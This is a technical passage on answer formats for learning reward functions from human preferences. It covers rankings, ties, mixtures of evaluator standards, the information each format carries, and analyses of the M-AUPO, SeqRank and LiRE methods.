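The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the best clip down. Building it from the worst clip up, by repeatedly picking the worst remaining clip with probability proportional to exp(−R), is just as natural but gives a different model. The table compares how often each clip would come last under each model.

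| Clip | Last in a Plackett-Luce ranking | Chosen as worst by a softmax rule on −R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The two models give the same probabilities for every ranking of three or more clips only if all the returns are equal. With two clips, they always give the same probabilities, because picking the worse clip also identifies the better one.

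The difference matters if an interface asks for the worst clip, or for both the best and the worst. If people are expected to look for the best clip first, a designer would add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the rankings that fit the answer. For A as best and D as worst, those rankings are ABCD and ACBD, and their probabilities add up to 0.47. A model that starts from the bottom may fit better if people look for failures first. Recording the order of people's clicks would help to decide between the two models.

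The formula also uses the same choice consistency, β, at every stage. An evaluator may choose the top clip carefully and then order the rest in a hurry. If β is 1 for the first choice and 0.5 afterwards, the later choices imply a gap of 1.0 between B and D instead of the true 2.0. Fitting one β to the whole ranking therefore makes the differences between poor clips look smaller than they are.

Splitting the ranking into pairs does not help when the lower ranks were chosen carelessly, because the pairs formed from those choices are also unreliable. One remedy is to train only on the first one or two places, using the top-m loss. Another is to estimate a separate β for each stage, which is possible when the same or similar clips appear at different places in different rankings. If the later values are close to the first, there is no reason to discard the lower ranks.

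People are more likely to be careless when they rank a long list. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to short lists because people have trouble comparing many items, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

### Ties within a ranking

An evaluator who ranks four clips may want to leave B and C level. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend Davidson's model of ties to allow this. At each stage the evaluator may choose one clip or several that tie for best. The probability of choosing a set T of t clips is

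P(T) proportional to δₜ · exp(average return of the clips in T)

The parameter δ₁ is 1, and δ₂, δ₃ and so on determine how common ties of each size are. For two clips this is Davidson's model, with δ₂ equal to 2ν in the earlier formula. When there is no tie, the odds between clips are the same as in Luce's model.

To rank clips with ties, the evaluator chooses the best clip or tied group, removes it and repeats. For example, suppose that δ₂ = 1, that larger ties never happen, and that the ranking is "A first, B and C tied, D last". The first stage has ten possible answers (four single clips and six pairs), and A alone has probability 0.27. In the second stage, the pair B and C has probability 0.25. Only D is left, so the ranking's probability is the product of these two, about 0.07. With ties allowed, the untied ranking A, B, C, D has probability 0.05, so the evaluator is more likely to tie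 B and C than to order them correctly.

Firth and colleagues show that for choices of the best item or items, with a separate strength for each item, the maximum likelihood fit depends only on each item's wins and the number of ties of each size. A two-way tie counts as half a win for each tied item, and a three-way tie as a third of a win. The half-and-half label for pairs follows the same principle.

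If ties of any size are allowed, the number of possible answers at the first stage grows quickly, from 15 for four clips to 63 for six and 1,023 for ten. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) notes that ties among more than four items may be prohibitive to compute. The computation is not a serious obstacle for rankings of four to six clips.

A designer also has to distinguish tied clips from clips that the evaluator left unordered. Someone who picks A as the best of four clips has not said that B, C and D are equal. Recording a three-way tie for second place would push the predicted returns of shuffling and toppling closer together, whereas the best-of-K loss doesn't assume any order among the clips that weren't chosen.

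### Finding several reward functions in one dataset

Everything above assumes that a single reward function underlies all the answers. If evaluators disagree about what is good, rankings can reveal disagreement that separate pairwise comparisons sometimes cannot.

Suppose half the evaluators judge by the returns used so far and the other half judge by those returns multiplied by −1. If 73 percent of the first group choose A over B, then 73 percent of the second choose B over A, and A is chosen 50 percent of the time overall. The same happens for every pair. A designer who sees one anonymous comparison at a time cannot distinguish these two groups from evaluators who have no preferences.

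Rankings of all four clips show the disagreement. The orders A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A would each make up about 13 percent of the answers, compared with 4 percent if nobody had a preference. Splitting the rankings into pairs and pooling the pairs would lose this evidence, because it depends on which pairwise answers occur together in the same ranking.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this to learn several reward functions at once. They assume that each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, and that function m is behind a share αₘ of the rankings. The likelihood is a weighted average of Plackett-Luce probabilities:

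P(ranking) = sum over m = 1 to M of αₘ · P(ranking, given reward function m)

The program estimates the reward functions and the shares together, from rankings that aren't labeled with the function that produced them. It chooses each new question to be as informative as possible about both.

This can work only if different mixtures predict different rankings. Myers and colleagues prove that a mixture is generically identifiable if

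M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. "Generically identifiable" means that, apart from rare coincidences, unlimited rankings of K trajectories determine the shares, and determine each reward function up to an added constant. For K = 6, the right-hand side is 2! = 2, so rankings of six trajectories are enough to separate two reward functions. For K = 4 or 5 the right-hand side is 1, and for K = 8 it is 6.

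The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. It extends a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which also proves that rankings of three or fewer items cannot always separate two Plackett-Luce models and that four items are enough. Six is therefore a cautious choice for two reward functions. The negative result shows only that for some mixtures, no number of anonymous pairs would be enough.

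The designer can often get the same evidence by recording who answered. If a person always applies the same standard, several comparisons from that person would show which group they belong to. Rankings are more useful when the standard changes between questions, as with a driver who is usually cautious but sometimes in a hurry. The model still assumes that the person applies one standard throughout each ranking.

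Myers and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trajectories of a simulated lunar lander and 351 trajectories of a robot arm placing a banana on one of three shelves. In one simulation, they drew 100 pairs of reward functions and had simulated evaluators answer 15 ranking questions, each with six trajectories. The two-function model's error fell with more answers, while a model with a single reward function did not improve. The error adds up a model's distance from both true functions, which puts the single-function model at a disadvantage because one function cannot be close to two very different ones.

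The researchers then recruited 24 people for the lander task. Before each ranking, they instructed participants to prefer either soft landings or staying in the air as long as possible, without giving the program this information. For the banana task, 26 people worked in pairs, and a randomly chosen member of the pair answered each question according to their own preferences. After 15 rankings, the researchers measured how well the learned rewards predicted new rankings.

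| Task | Log-likelihood per ranking, single reward function | Log-likelihood per ranking, two reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Lander | −8.23 | −5.91 |
| Banana | −5.21 | −4.70 |

The difference was statistically significant for the lander task but not for the banana task. Six trajectories can be ranked in 720 ways, so random guessing would score −6.58 if the scores use natural logarithms. On the lander task, the two-function model assigned people's rankings about twice the probability that random guessing would, and the single-function model did worse than guessing.

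However, the single-function model was crude. It summed the features of the top trajectory in each ranking and scaled the sum to a fixed length, ignoring the order of the other five trajectories. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using the whole ranking. A single reward function fitted with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood would have been a fairer comparison.

Choosing informative questions also reduced the number needed. In the lander study, the program predicted as well after 9 or 10 chosen questions as after 15 random ones. On the banana task, the reduction was about 10 percent.

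A designer has to set M, the number of reward functions in the model, in advance and may not know how many standards the evaluators have. In another simulation, with five reward functions and rankings of six trajectories, models with M = 5 or M = 7 made the best predictions, and only M = 1 was significantly worse. The identifiability condition does not cover this case because five functions would require rankings of eight. The method may have worked anyway because each reward depended on only three features, so answers to different questions constrained the same few weights.

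## How much information can each answer format carry?

A ranking of four clips has 24 possible values and a binary answer has two, so a ranking can carry more information. How much more depends on how noisy the evaluator's answers are.

### The ceiling, and what noise removes from it

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. The maximum is therefore 1 bit for a binary choice, 1.58 bits with a tie button, 2 bits for four grades, log₂ K bits for choosing the best of K clips, and log₂(K!) bits for ranking them all. With eight clips, choosing the best carries at most 3 bits and a full ranking at most 15.3.

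An answer reaches its ceiling only if the program finds every value equally likely beforehand and the evaluator never errs. What the answer reveals about the reward is the mutual information between the two:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the evaluator will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the reward function exactly, because the evaluator's answers are noisy.

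Suppose a program has the returns of four clips (2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0) but no information about which return belongs to which clip. It needs 4.58 bits to match every return to its clip. The table shows how many bits one answer contributes if the evaluator follows the models in the earlier sections and the program picks the two clips for a pairwise question at random.

| Answer | Ceiling | Program's uncertainty | Evaluator's uncertainty | Information |
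|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Better of two, in four grades (τ = 2) | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| Best of four | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Ranking of four | 4.58 | 4.58 | 3.26 | 1.32 |

Four grades and a best-of-four choice both double the maximum information a binary answer can carry, but they raise the information actually carried by only 35 and 45 percent, respectively. Most of the extra variety in the answers is noise. The ranking carries four times the information of a binary answer, but this is still less than a third of what the program needs.

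### Choosing questions by their expected information

Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula to decide what to ask. The program keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each possible question, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each candidate, and it asks the question with the highest mutual information. With N candidates, the score of a question is

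(1/N) · sum over answers q and candidates ω of P(q | ω) · log₂[P(q | ω) / P̄(q)]

where P̄(q) is the average probability of answer q across the candidates. In the simulations, the program scored 500,000 randomly generated questions against 100 candidates.

Subtracting the evaluator's uncertainty steers the program towards questions the evaluator finds easy. Suppose the program estimates that two clips differ by exactly 3.0, with each equally likely to be the better one, and that another two differ by exactly 0.2, again with each equally likely to be better. The program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for both pairs, but the evaluator's is 0.28 bits for the first and 0.99 for the second. The first question therefore yields 0.72 bits and the second 0.007, about a hundredth as much. Two identical clips yield nothing. An easy question also yields little if the program can already predict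 the answer, because the first term, the program's own uncertainty, is then small.

In the user study, each participant answered 15 information-based questions and 15 chosen by volume removal, a rule meant to eliminate as many candidates as possible. Participants rated the information-based questions easier in all three environments. In the two simulated tasks where the team asked for a final judgment, participants also preferred the trajectory learned from their answers to those questions.

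"Easy" here means easy according to the choice model, so a question about two long, complicated clips with very different returns counts as easy even if a person would struggle to follow them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that how well the method works depends on how accurately it models the human.

The program picks one question at a time because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. With log(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence, this greedy method gathers at least a share 1 − ε of that sequence's information. For example, three times as many questions are enough to gather at least 95 percent.

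The same framework gives a rule for when to stop. Each question Q gets a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer, and the program looks for the question with the highest value of

information − c(Q)

The program should stop asking questions if and only if every question it could ask now would give information worth less than its cost. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a series of questions gives at most the sum of the information each would give if asked now. So if no single question is worth its cost now, no series of questions is either.

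To use the rule, someone has to decide how many bits of information would justify a minute of the evaluator's time. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this number on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, for whom the rule stopped at nearly the best point. The proof also assumes that a question takes the same amount of time whenever the program asks it. If evaluators get faster with practice, a series of questions could be worthwhile even if the first one alone is not.

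The criterion can be applied to any answer format because it requires only a probability for each answer. A program could use it to compare a pair, a graded pair and a ranking, subtracting a different penalty from each score.

### Grades help most on clear-cut pairs

Mutual information depends on what the program already believes. To compare formats without specifying those beliefs, we can use Fisher information, which describes how sharply an answer pins down an unknown quantity near its true value. For a reward gap Δ, it is

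I(Δ) = sum over answers of (slope of the answer's probability with respect to Δ)² / (the answer's probability)

With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·I). A binary answer has I = σ(Δ)·[1 − σ(Δ)], which is 0.25 when the gap is zero. A hundred such answers give a standard error of 0.2.

For graded answers, take the ordinal model, in which thresholds divide a noisy perceived gap into M grades. Let uₘ be the probability that the perceived gap falls below the upper threshold of grade m, with u₀ = 0 and u_M = 1. For a threshold at t, this probability is σ(t − Δ), and its slope is −u(1 − u). The probability of grade m is pₘ = uₘ − uₘ₋₁, so its slope is

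−[uₘ(1 − uₘ) − uₘ₋₁(1 − uₘ₋₁)] = −pₘ·(1 − uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

Squaring this, dividing by pₘ and adding up the grades gives

I = sum over m of pₘ·(1 − uₘ − uₘ₋₁)²

The area under the curve (1 − 2u)² between uₘ₋₁ and uₘ is pₘ·(1 − uₘ − uₘ₋₁)² + pₘ³/3, and the areas for all the grades add up to 1/3. The Fisher information therefore simplifies to

I = (1/3)·(1 − sum over m of pₘ³)

This holds for any thresholds and any gap. If all M grades are equally likely, each pₘ is 1/M and the information is (1/3)(1 − 1/M²). That is 0.25 for two grades, 0.296 for three, 0.3125 for four and 0.333 for a very fine slider. When two clips are equally good, grades can therefore add at most a third to the information in a binary answer, and four grades provide three-quarters of that gain. The limit of 1/3 is the information in the gap as the evaluator perceives it, so a slider cannot exceed it however many labels it has.

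The picture changes when the gap is large, as the table shows for four pairs of walking clips.

| Comparison | Gap Δ | Binary answer | With a tie button (θ = 2) | Four grades (τ = 2) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.290 | 0.333 |
| B against D | 2.0 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.273 | 0.333 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.199 | 0.333 |

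A binary answer becomes less informative as the gap grows because almost everyone gives the same answer. The ceiling stays at 0.333 because the evaluator's perception is equally noisy for large and small gaps. Four grades carry 2.6 times as much information as a binary answer at a gap of 2 and 4.4 times as much at a gap of 3, but only 19 percent more on the close pair.

Finer grades are useful for distinguishing a big difference between trajectories from a very big one. On subtle pairs, noise hides the extra detail. A reward model needs the sizes of large gaps if it has to weigh falling over against slow walking, but not if it only has to pick the best of several good gaits.

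"Large" here means large relative to the evaluator's noise. For someone with a choice consistency of β = 3, a true gap of 1 produces the same answers as a gap of 3 in the table. Careful evaluators therefore gain more from grades than erratic ones do. In simulation, Wilde and colleagues' slider roughly halved the number of questions, perhaps partly because its noise was small compared with its length.

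### A best-of-K choice is never worth more than two comparisons

With K clips there are K unknown returns, so the Fisher information is a K × K matrix. For one softmax choice with probabilities pᵢ, the diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ. The sum of the diagonal entries is a convenient measure of total information.

If the clips are equally good, every pᵢ is 1/K and the total is K·(1/K)·(1 − 1/K) = 1 − 1/K. For a pairwise comparison it is 1/2. Measured in pairwise answers, a best-of-K choice is therefore worth

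2(1 − 1/K)

which approaches 2 but never reaches it.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the information in a ranking adds up over its successive choices, from K clips down to two:

(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A ranking is therefore worth 2(K − H_K) pairwise answers.

| Clips shown (K) | Best-of-K choice | Full ranking | Pairs the ranking implies |
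|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 3.83 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 10.56 | 28 |

So a ranking of four clips gives as precise an estimate of the returns as 3.83 separate comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs. These figures are for equally good clips, but the bits calculated earlier for four unequal clips gave similar ratios, 1.4 for the best-of-four choice and 4.0 for the ranking.

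The best-of-K figure is surprisingly low, given that choosing one clip from eight implies seven comparisons, but all seven depend on the evaluator's impression of that one clip. If it won only because the evaluator overrated it, all seven are wrong together. The answer also leaves the seven losers unordered. A ranking orders them too, and each further choice adds nearly two comparisons' worth of information until only a few clips remain.

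These formats carry no information about the overall level of the returns. With a "neither" button, the Fisher information about that level is P(neither)·[1 − P(neither)], which is 0.23 for C and D under the outside-option model.

### Theorems on the number of questions

Fisher information describes how precisely a large number of answers determines the returns. Related theoretical work concerns how many answers a program needs to find a good item when it chooses which items to show. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) consider a program that shows k of n items at a time and aims to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an item that would beat the best one with probability above ½ − ε.

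If the evaluator names only the winner, the number of questions needed is of the order

(n/ε²)·log(1/δ)

whatever the size of the set. Showing fifty items at once is no better, in this sense, than showing two. As Saha and Gopalan explain it, testing more items together should help, but each item then has more competitors for the top spot, and the two effects cancel. If the evaluator instead ranks the top m items, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and the paper gives algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same pattern when the goal is to put all n items in order.

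These results agree with the Fisher calculation. "Of the order" ignores constant factors, and an answer that names only the winner is worth at most two comparisons, however large the set. Each further place in a ranking adds at most two more, so the value of the top m places grows roughly in proportion to m.

The 2018 result describes the worst case, in which many items are close to the best. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) gives a bound that depends on the items' actual strengths. For winner-only answers, the bound includes the average strength of the k strongest items. If strength is exp(R), scaled so that the best item has strength 1, this average is near 1 when the top items are well matched, and larger sets then help little. It is near 1/k when one item is far ahead, because a single answer can then rule out many poor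 items. For the walking clips, the average falls from 0.68 with pairs to 0.43 with all four clips. Best-of-K choices are therefore better suited to finding one outstanding clip than to separating several good ones.

The absolute numbers in these theorems are less useful than the comparisons between formats. For 100 items with ε and δ both at 0.05, the expression above comes to about 120,000 questions before any constant factor. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 questions. The theorems treat the items as unrelated, whereas a reward model learns about one clip from similar clips.

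Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study how accurately m rankings of k items each can determine the strengths of n items. For any unbiased method, the total squared error is at least

(n − 1)² / [m·k·(1 − H_k/k)]

This is the ranking value derived above multiplied by the number of rankings, since k·(1 − H_k/k) = k − H_k. Maximum likelihood and splitting the rankings into pairs both come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error if each evaluator gets a random selection of items.

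Hajek and colleagues also consider an oracle that reveals the evaluator's noisy impression of every item as a number. Even then, the error would shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/(m·k), the same rate as with rankings. So once people rank the clips they have watched, asking for more detail about the same clips can improve the accuracy only by a constant factor.

The error bound also depends on which clips appear together. If the items fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, the bound is infinite, however long the rankings are. With trajectories, this could happen if every question drew its clips from a single stage of training. Features shared by early and late clips would help a reward model link the two groups, but it would be safer to include a few questions that mix them.

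### M-AUPO: a guarantee that improves with the size of the set

Until recently, the theory of preference-based reinforcement learning did not show this advantage for rankings. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 upper bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to K², where K is the number of clips ranked, and two later bounds for related problems grow in proportion to K³. Taken literally, these bounds suggest that an evaluator who ranks eight clips teaches the program less than one who compares two.

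The problem was in the analysis. The information in a choice from K clips depends on products of two choice probabilities, pᵢpⱼ, each of order 1/K². Using the smallest possible product for every pair introduces a factor of K² without accounting for the larger number of pairs. It also introduces a factor that grows exponentially with B, the largest allowed size of the reward weights, because very unequal returns make some choices extremely rare.

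*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves a guarantee that improves with K, the maximum number of actions the evaluator ranks in each round. In a round, the program receives a situation, such as a prompt for a language model, and chooses the actions for the evaluator to rank. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After T rounds, the program outputs a policy. The guarantee limits the policy's suboptimality gap, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's.

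Their algorithm, M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), repeats three steps:

1. It chooses the set of actions with the highest average uncertainty, which measures how poorly the answers so far determine the differences in reward within the set.
2. It receives the evaluator's ranking of the set.
3. It adjusts the reward weights by small steps, one for each stage of the ranking or one for each pair, without revisiting earlier rounds.

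At the end, the policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward in each situation.

The guarantee follows from how the program chooses the sets. A policy makes a serious mistake only if the program's estimate of the difference between the best action and the one the policy picks is still uncertain. The program could have chosen those two actions as its set in any round. Since it chose the set with the highest average uncertainty, that set was at least as uncertain as the pair. Ranking a set reduces the uncertainty about every action in it, so ranking a larger set removes more. The total uncertainty about d weights is limited, so with larger sets the average must fall sooner, and the uncertainty about the pair falls with it.

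Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that fades faster with T, the suboptimality gap is at most of the order

(d/T)·√(sum over rounds t of 1/|Sₜ|)

where |Sₜ| is the size of the set in round t. If every set has K actions, this is d/√(K·T). The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of d/(K·√T).

The two bounds differ by a factor of √K. Going from pairs to rankings of eight would cut the number of rounds needed for a given shortfall to a quarter according to the upper bound, and at best to a sixteenth according to the lower bound. The Fisher calculation supports the slower rate, because 2(K − H_K) eventually grows in proportion to K, not K². The proof of the lower bound also seems to overcount the information in a ranking. It divides the ranking into as many as K choices and, for each choice, adds up the evidence about every action at full weight.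 Weighting each action by its probability of being chosen, as the preceding line of the proof does, would make the total grow like K. So M-AUPO is probably close to the best possible, and the lower bound is probably too low.

The fading term is a more serious limitation. It is on the order of d²·K⁴·exp(6B)/T if the program trains on the Plackett-Luce loss and d²·exp(6B)/T if it splits rankings into pairs. With five features, B = 1 and rankings of four, the main term exceeds the fading term only after about 16 million rounds with pairs and a trillion with the Plackett-Luce loss, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an improvement at any realistic number of rankings.

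In the experiments, larger sets helped much sooner. In a simulation with five features and 100 actions, sets ranged from two to ten actions, and larger sets gave a smaller suboptimality gap after 200 rounds. With up to five actions per set, the gap was 0.04 for M-AUPO trained on the Plackett-Luce loss and 0.02 for M-AUPO trained on pairs. Random sets of five gave 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. Larger sets also helped on two collections of written answers to questions, where a reward model supplied the rankings. All these tests counted each ranking as one round, whether the simulated evaluator ranked two actions or ten.

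Splitting the rankings into pairs worked better, even though the full likelihood uses slightly more of their information. The Plackett-Luce version has to average over possible rankings when it chooses a set, and Lee, Yi and Oh attribute its weaker results to errors in approximating that average. The difference comes from how the program picks its questions, so it is not evidence that pairs contain more information.

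### When the figures are too high

The figures for grades apply only if the designer knows the thresholds. Estimating one threshold shared by all evaluators loses little information, because every answer contributes to the estimate. Estimating a separate threshold for each evaluator loses more, because a large gap between the trajectories and a generous grader can produce the same answers. The loss is greatest on clear-cut pairs, where grades otherwise help most.

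The figures for choices and rankings assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct. When an evaluator keeps three copies of clip A together and ranks them against B, as in the earlier example, the ranking carries only as much information as one comparison, not 3.83. Some departures from the model don't cause this loss. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) shows that splitting answers into pairs can be just as efficient under many other noise distributions, even without independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, this result requires the noise to be independent across items, which it isn't for near-copies.

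Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that people judge eight clips as consistently as two. Fisher information about the returns is proportional to β², so a modest loss of consistency (a lower β) can cancel the gain from a richer answer. For equally good clips and an evaluator with β = 1 on pairs, the table shows how low β can fall with each format before one answer carries no more information than a binary one.

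| Answer | Value at β = 1, in pairwise answers | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely grades | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Best of four | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Best of eight | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| Ranking of four | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Ranking of eight | 10.56 | 0.31 |

A best-of-four choice loses its advantage over a binary choice if the evaluator becomes 18 percent less consistent, which could easily happen when someone must remember four clips. A ranking of four keeps some advantage until consistency has fallen by about half. A designer can measure the drop by having the same people answer both binary and four-clip questions about the same clips and fitting a separate β to each format.

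## Do ranked trajectories train better policies than independent pairs?

Judgments may be less consistent when evaluators compare four clips at once. A program can avoid this by asking about two clips at a time and building the ranking from the answers. The evaluator still compares pairs, and only the choice of which clips to pair changes.

### Building a list from simple answers

With independent pairs, the program draws two new clips for every question, so 100 answers cover 200 clips. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) proposes SeqRank, which compares each new clip with one the evaluator has already seen. The sequential version uses the most recent clip, and the root version uses the best clip so far. If the evaluator prefers A to B and B to D, the program adds "A beats D" to the training data without asking.

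Suppose the four walking clips arrive in the order D, B, C, A and the evaluator makes no mistakes. Sequential comparison gives "B beats D", "B beats C" and "A beats C", and no other pair can be inferred from these. Root comparison gives the same first two answers but then compares A with B, the best clip so far. Since A wins, the program can infer that A also beats C and D. The three answers therefore order five of the six possible pairs, all except C and D.

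*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes LiRE, a method that builds a complete ranking of clips. It places each new clip by binary search. The evaluator compares the new clip with one near the middle of the list, and the answer determines which half to search next. If the evaluator judges the two clips equal, the new clip joins the other one's group.

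| New clip | Compared with | Answer | List so far, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | – | D |
| B | D | B is better | D, B |
| C | D | C is better | D, B (C not yet placed) |
| C | B | B is better | D, C, B |
| A | C | A is better | D, C, B (A not yet placed) |
| A | B | A is better | D, C, B, A |

After five answers, all four clips are ranked. LiRE then trains the reward model on all six pairs from the list, giving each clip in a tied pair a label of 0.5.

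The evaluator directly judged every pair except A and D, the pair with the largest gap. If there are no ties, any method that sorts clips by comparing them must directly compare every two clips that end up next to each other, because no other answers could settle their order. It can therefore infer only pairs that are further apart.

### Why more pairs do not mean more information

Hwang and colleagues define feedback efficiency as the number of training pairs divided by the number of answers. It is 1 for independent pairs. For long runs of randomly ordered clips, it averages 1.39 for sequential comparison and 2 for root comparison. In the LiRE example it is only 6/5, or 1.2, but it rises quickly with the list's length because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. In LiRE's main experiments, 100 answers produced a list of about 47 clips in nine groups, with a feedback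 efficiency of 11.3.

The program calculates the extra pairs from the same answers, which adds no information about what the evaluator wants, so each answer did not carry 11 times as much information. A choice between "better", "worse" and "equal" carries at most 1.58 bits, so 100 answers carry at most 158 bits.

The extra pairs add no new constraint on the order, because a reward model gives each clip a single return. If it places A above B and B above D, it must place A above D. Training on "A beats D" as well only pushes those two returns further apart.

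Choi and colleagues argue that a list reveals the relative strength of preferences, because the gap between A and D must be larger than the gap between A and B. But this follows from the order alone, which doesn't show whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and D. In a long list, the number of clips between two others gives a rough idea of their gap, but that number also depends on which clips the program happened to draw.

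One mistaken answer can also produce several wrong labels. In the example, an evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model has a 23 percent chance of preferring C to A. A would then almost certainly be ranked between D and C, and the training data would contain two wrong labels, "C beats A" and "B beats A", although the evaluator never compared A with B. Counting these as two independent observations would give the mistake too much weight.

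A ranked list compares the same clip with several others, which links the answers together and may help a reward model put clips on a common scale. The extra pairs from the list may also make training easier, even though they contain no new information.

Hwang and colleagues prove that training error falls faster with more inferred pairs, but they count one model update per batch of pairs. A designer could get more updates from independent pairs by going through them more often. The proven bounds on error for new data shrink at the same rate for root comparison and independent pairs, and more slowly for sequential comparison.

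### What SeqRank gained

The main SeqRank experiments used error-free simulated answers and ten runs for each task. On six robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 66 percent with independent pairs, 67 percent with sequential comparison and 82 percent with root comparison. On five movement tasks, root comparison raised the average score by 29 percent, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from one task, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk.

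Sequential comparison produced about 39 percent more training pairs than independent sampling but hardly improved success on the robot-arm tasks. Root comparison produced even more pairs, but it also differed in comparing each new clip with the best one so far, which may have taught the reward model more about good behavior. Training on the answers to root comparisons without the inferred pairs would show how much the extra pairs and the choice of comparisons each contributed.

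Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with 35 people on a simulated running robot. Five of them gave 200 answers to train a robot from scratch, and the other 30 gave 20 answers to adjust one that had already been trained. In training from scratch, root comparison raised the average reward by 48 percent over independent pairs, and sequential comparison raised it by 39 percent. On a five-point satisfaction scale, where higher scores meant less stress, participants gave average ratings of 2.2 to independent pairs, 3.0 to sequential comparison and 3.9 to root comparison. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favorite.

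With 800 answers, a physical robot arm successfully placed a block 34 percent of the time using independent pairs, 41 percent using sequential comparison and 51 percent using root comparison. These results favor root comparison more consistently than the theory does, but the sample of five people training one simulated robot from scratch is small.

### LiRE changed two things at once

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed collection of recordings. Popular offline datasets are poor tests of a reward model because algorithms that stay close to the recorded behavior can do well on them even with a completely wrong reward. The researchers therefore made new datasets from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one task, pressing a button from above, an agent succeeded 88 percent of the time with the true reward and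 12 percent of the time when every reward was zero.

A program answered the questions using the true rewards. It labeled two segments equal if their returns differed by less than 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 250. The main experiments used 500 or 1,000 answers and six runs per method. LiRE started a new list after every 100 answers.

With 500 answers, success on the button task was 67 percent for LiRE, 18 percent for SeqRank and 10 percent for independent pairs. But LiRE also used a different choice rule. The other two methods used the softmax rule, whereas LiRE keeps all returns positive and uses a linear rule,

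P(clip 1 wins) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

The two rules give the same probabilities only if the returns in the linear rule are proportional to the exponentials of the returns in the softmax rule. Under the linear rule, the walking clips would then have returns of 7.4 for A, 2.7 for B, 2.2 for C and 0.4 for D. The gap between A and B is half the gap between B and D under the softmax rule, but about twice that gap under the linear rule, so the linear rule gives an agent that can already shuffle a stronger incentive to stride.

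The next table separates the two changes. It shows the percentage of successful attempts after 500 answers.

| Task | Independent pairs, softmax | Lists, softmax | Independent pairs, linear | Lists, linear (LiRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 10 | 13 | 37 | 67 |
| Close box | 10 | 23 | 11 | 52 |
| Turn dial | 50 | 66 | 77 | 79 |
| Sweep | 80 | 83 | 78 | 78 |
| Press button behind wall | 0 | 1 | 8 | 79 |
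| Sweep into hole | 25 | 25 | 50 | 49 |
| Open drawer | 98 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Pull lever | 51 | 58 | 70 | 96 |
| Average | 40 | 46 | 54 | 75 |

On average, lists alone added about 5 percentage points and the linear rule alone added 13. Together they added 34, about 16 more than the sum of their separate effects. With the linear rule, lists helped a great deal on four tasks and made almost no difference on the other four.

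SeqRank also did better with the linear rule, but its average of 62 percent was still below LiRE's 75 percent. The SeqRank version used here appears to be the sequential one, since Choi and colleagues list its theoretical feedback efficiency as 1.39. The root version, which did better in SeqRank's own experiments, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Did the lists help, or did the model just train for longer?

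The reward models may have received different amounts of training, which complicates these results. The researchers trained each model for 300 epochs in batches of 512 pairs. An epoch is normally one pass through all the training pairs. Five hundred independent pairs fit in one batch, so the model is updated once per epoch. LiRE's lists turn 500 answers into about 5,700 pairs, so its model is updated 11 or 12 times per epoch. If the researchers counted epochs this way, LiRE's model received more than ten times as many updates.

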